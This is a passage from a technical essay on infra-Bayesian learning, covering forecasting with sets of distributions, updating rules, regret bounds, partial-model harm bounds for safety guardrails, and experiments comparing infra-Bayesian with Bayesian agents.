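After 100 pairs, the odds favour B by about two million to one. The learner then gives every even bit a 20% chance of being 1, although the even bits are always 0. Model A was exactly right about the even bits, but it lost its weight because it also had to forecast the odd ones.

A third model with A's even bits and B's odd bits would fix this case. More generally, a Bayesian who kept separate models for the even and odd bits, with independent priors, would learn the even bits whatever the odd bits were. So ordinary Bayes is enough for someone who knows in advance how to divide up the data.

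Let E be the set of *all* distributions in which the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits can be anything, including the output of a process that no computer could run. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained why averaging over such a set would defeat its purpose. Any average that the learner can compute gives definite forecasts for the odd bits, so a learner that uses one is assuming that those bits are simple enough to compute. Averaging E evenly gives model A, which loses to B.

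To forecast with sets, Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. In a simple version, each hypothesis has a gambler who bets only on the things that the hypothesis constrains, and the market chooses prices that keep the gamblers' total wealth constant whatever happens. Suppose E's gambler starts with a millionth of the wealth and stakes all of it on 0 before each even bit. If the market's forecast for 0 is 80%, the gambler's wealth grows by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. It can never grow more than a millionfold, so:

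total log loss on the even bits ≤ ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats

This is the same ln(1/w) bound, but it applies only to the even bits and holds whatever the odd bits are. The odd bits could depend on the forecasts, like the output of the contrarian program that defeats every computable predictor.

Kosoy proves more generally that, for any countable list of such sets, some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to every set on the list that contains the true distribution. This convergence is weaker than what a Bayesian gets when the true distribution is among its hypotheses. That Bayesian's forecasts eventually become reliable arbitrarily far ahead. Kosoy also notes that an older method, "sleeping experts", already handles next-bit prediction in this example by letting experts abstain at certain times. Sets can express more than abstention. For example, a set can require only that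 the next digit be odd, or that each of a noisy sensor's three readings have a probability of at least 10%.

### Updating a set

The obvious way to update a set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member. However, an agent that does this and then looks at the new worst case may abandon a plan that it was right to make. Kosoy and Appel give an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then has to say "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, with no probabilities between them, and these are the rewards:

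| | Heads, says "heads" | Heads, says "tails" | Tails, says "heads" | Tails, says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best fixed plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. It earns 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that comes up earns 1 on average in the first and 0.25 in the second, so its worst case is 0.25.

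Now the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately, both answers have a worst case of 0, so it has no reason to stick to its plan. A bonus of 0.01 for saying "heads" would make it switch.

The remedy is to keep track of what each environment would have paid if the coin had landed tails. Each member of the set becomes a pair (m, b), where m is a distribution that may add up to less than 1 and b is a constant added to the expected reward. In the notation of Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, with the scale factor absorbed into m, an observation L changes the pair as follows:

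(m, b) → (m·L, b + m((1 − L)·g))

Here m·L is the part of m consistent with the observation, g is the reward for each possible history, and the added term is the expected reward from histories that the observation has ruled out. The agent then rescales the whole set, which doesn't change the ranking of its actions.

After heads, b is 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second. Saying "tails" is then worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while saying "heads" is worth 1 and 0.25, so the agent keeps to its plan.

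The formula contains the rewards, so the updated beliefs depend on what the agent values. This makes the rule awkward to use in a proposal like Scientist AI, which is meant to keep prediction separate from goals. Kosoy's betting market doesn't have this problem because it produces only forecasts.

### What the regret bounds promise

For agents, the main theorems bound regret. Let V be the best worst-case reward per round that an agent could secure if it knew which set was true. Over T rounds:

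regret = T·V − expected total reward

Suppose each pair of bits is one round, and the learner can bet $1 at even odds on each bit or decline. If the learner knows only E, its best worst-case plan is to bet on 0 for the even bit and decline the odd one, so V is $1. Low regret then means earning at least about $1 per pair, but it doesn't guarantee the extra 80 cents the learner could earn by betting that the odd bits are 1s.

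Several sets can be true at once, though. Suppose the class also contains a smaller set in which each odd bit has at least an 85% chance of being 1. If that set is also true, its V is $1.70. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that a learner with low regret against every set must earn about as much as the most favourable true set guarantees.

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, each hypothesis assigns a set of outcome distributions to every action. The true distribution can be a different member of that set each round and can depend on everything that has happened so far. Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds proportional to √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithms, for problems with linear constraints on the outcomes and for repeated episodes with finitely many states and actions. With √T regret, the average shortfall per round falls by a factor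 of ten when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. They call their realizability assumption "much weaker and more realistic", but their algorithms are not computationally efficient.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case with an efficient learner. Its regret also grows like √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithms. The conditions are strict:

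- Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a known linear function of both.
- Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome, and one of the hypotheses is true.
- The solutions of these equations must stay clear of merely grazing the edge of the outcome ball.

The learner may never discover all the true equations, because nature may use only some of the outcomes those equations allow. It doesn't need to, since outcomes that nature never uses don't affect the learner's reward. However, Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalizations of this problem are NP-hard, so an efficient learner for them is very unlikely to exist.

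Related results cover prediction alone. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) lets a learner name several possible labels. The learner makes a mistake if none of them is correct or if the true hypothesis rules any of them out. For every hypothesis class, the best guaranteed number of mistakes over N rounds is roughly constant, proportional to √N, or N. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict sequences, counting a forecast as wrong only if the true hypothesis rules it out.

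A regret bound does not guarantee safety, because a learner with √T regret can make many mistakes while it learns, and the first could be fatal. Appel and Kosoy's framework does not model fatal mistakes. Its true hypothesis offers the same worst-case values in every round, so an early mistake never removes a good option.

### Harm bounds from partial theories

The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues needs a complete true theory among its hypotheses. In the earlier example, it dropped a theory that assigned an action a 40% risk because that theory predicted everything else 0.01 nats worse per observation. A partial theory could assign the same risk without predicting the other data. Those data would then leave its weight unchanged, so the guardrail would keep the warning.

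Burgess and Cohen develop this idea in *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, using models that are active only for some predictions. A weather model, for example, can abstain when the next observation is about politics. Tyra Burgess reports a proof that the combined forecasts become accurate whenever an accurate partial model is active. A second theorem gives a harm bound that holds with probability 1 − δ on the same steps. It was still open whether the bound eventually becomes tight. The work appears to exist only as a poster, with no paper by early December 2026.

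The earlier argument that a true theory's weight is unlikely to fall far also applies to an accurate partial theory, provided that only the active theories update and their total weight stays the same. The partial theory's weight doesn't change on steps where it is inactive, so with probability at least 1 − δ it never falls below δ times its starting value. In that case, a guardrail that uses the highest harm probability among the active theories whose weight is above that level won't underestimate the risk while the accurate theory is active.

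This bound improves on the original because the theory has to be right only about its own subject, such as the effects of a certain class of drugs.

It still has to be *exactly* right there, because a small error on every active step would eventually shrink its weight towards zero. Sets can help with this too. To cover infinite classes, Appel and Kosoy replace a model with the set of all distributions within a fixed Hellinger distance of it, so a theory that is nearly right becomes a set that contains the truth. But this also raises the worst-case risk. On the scale used earlier, a distance of 0.1 turns a 1% risk into almost 4% and a zero risk into about 1%. To certify that a risk is below one in a million, the distance would have to be 0.001 or less.

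The guardrail must also handle cases where no accurate theory is active. If it treats inactive theories as abstaining, the bound doesn't cover the action. If it treats them as sets that allow any level of harm, the worst case is certain harm and it blocks everything. Partial theories make it easier for some hypothesis to be right about a danger, but someone still has to ensure that the theories cover every action that matters.

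If the data never bear on a partial theory's claim, the theory's weight stays the same whether the claim is true or false, so a theory that gives a false warning keeps its weight too.

### The price of the worst case

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for small problems in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next. In one experiment, each of two slot machines pays out with a probability that can change every round, between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always plays the second, even if the first has always paid more often. This is sensible if an opponent controls the machines, since the opponent could have set past payouts to mislead the agent, but if nobody controls them, the agent may give up a lot of money.

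They measured this cost in another experiment, where the machine that usually pays more may also carry a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether the world was risky or safe, while the ordinary Bayesian agent started with a probability. Both chose the action that looked best at each step:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
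|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a bad prior caused, but its median regret was 99 times as high when most worlds were safe. Aryal and colleagues describe the bad prior as misspecified, but the Bayesian agent still gave the risky world a weight of 1%, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses.

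A worst-case rule can also help where a Bayesian would need a model of an opponent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, both known in advance and each with an even chance of either answer. An opponent who can predict both the answers and the bets chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who thinks the choice of question is unrelated to the answers will bet. The chance of being right on both questions is only one in four, so the opponent can make the Bayesian lose three times out of four, for an average loss of 47.5 cents. An agent that uses the worst-case rule, with a set of distributions that includes every way of choosing the question, declines to bet.

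How well this works depends on which sets someone chooses. A very wide set is likely to contain the truth but may not rule out any disaster, while a narrow one gives useful guarantees but can itself be misspecified. For example, a single 1 among the even bits refutes E and bankrupts its gambler. A looser set, in which each even bit has at least a 99% chance of being 0, could survive an occasional 1, but its guarantee would be weaker.

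It is unclear what the equivalent sets would be for web text, or how a network would learn them. Nobody appears to have demonstrated infra-Bayesian learning at the scale of a language model. Aryal and colleagues' agent works with a short list of hypotheses and finitely many outcomes, and they leave large hypothesis classes and neural-network approximations to future work.
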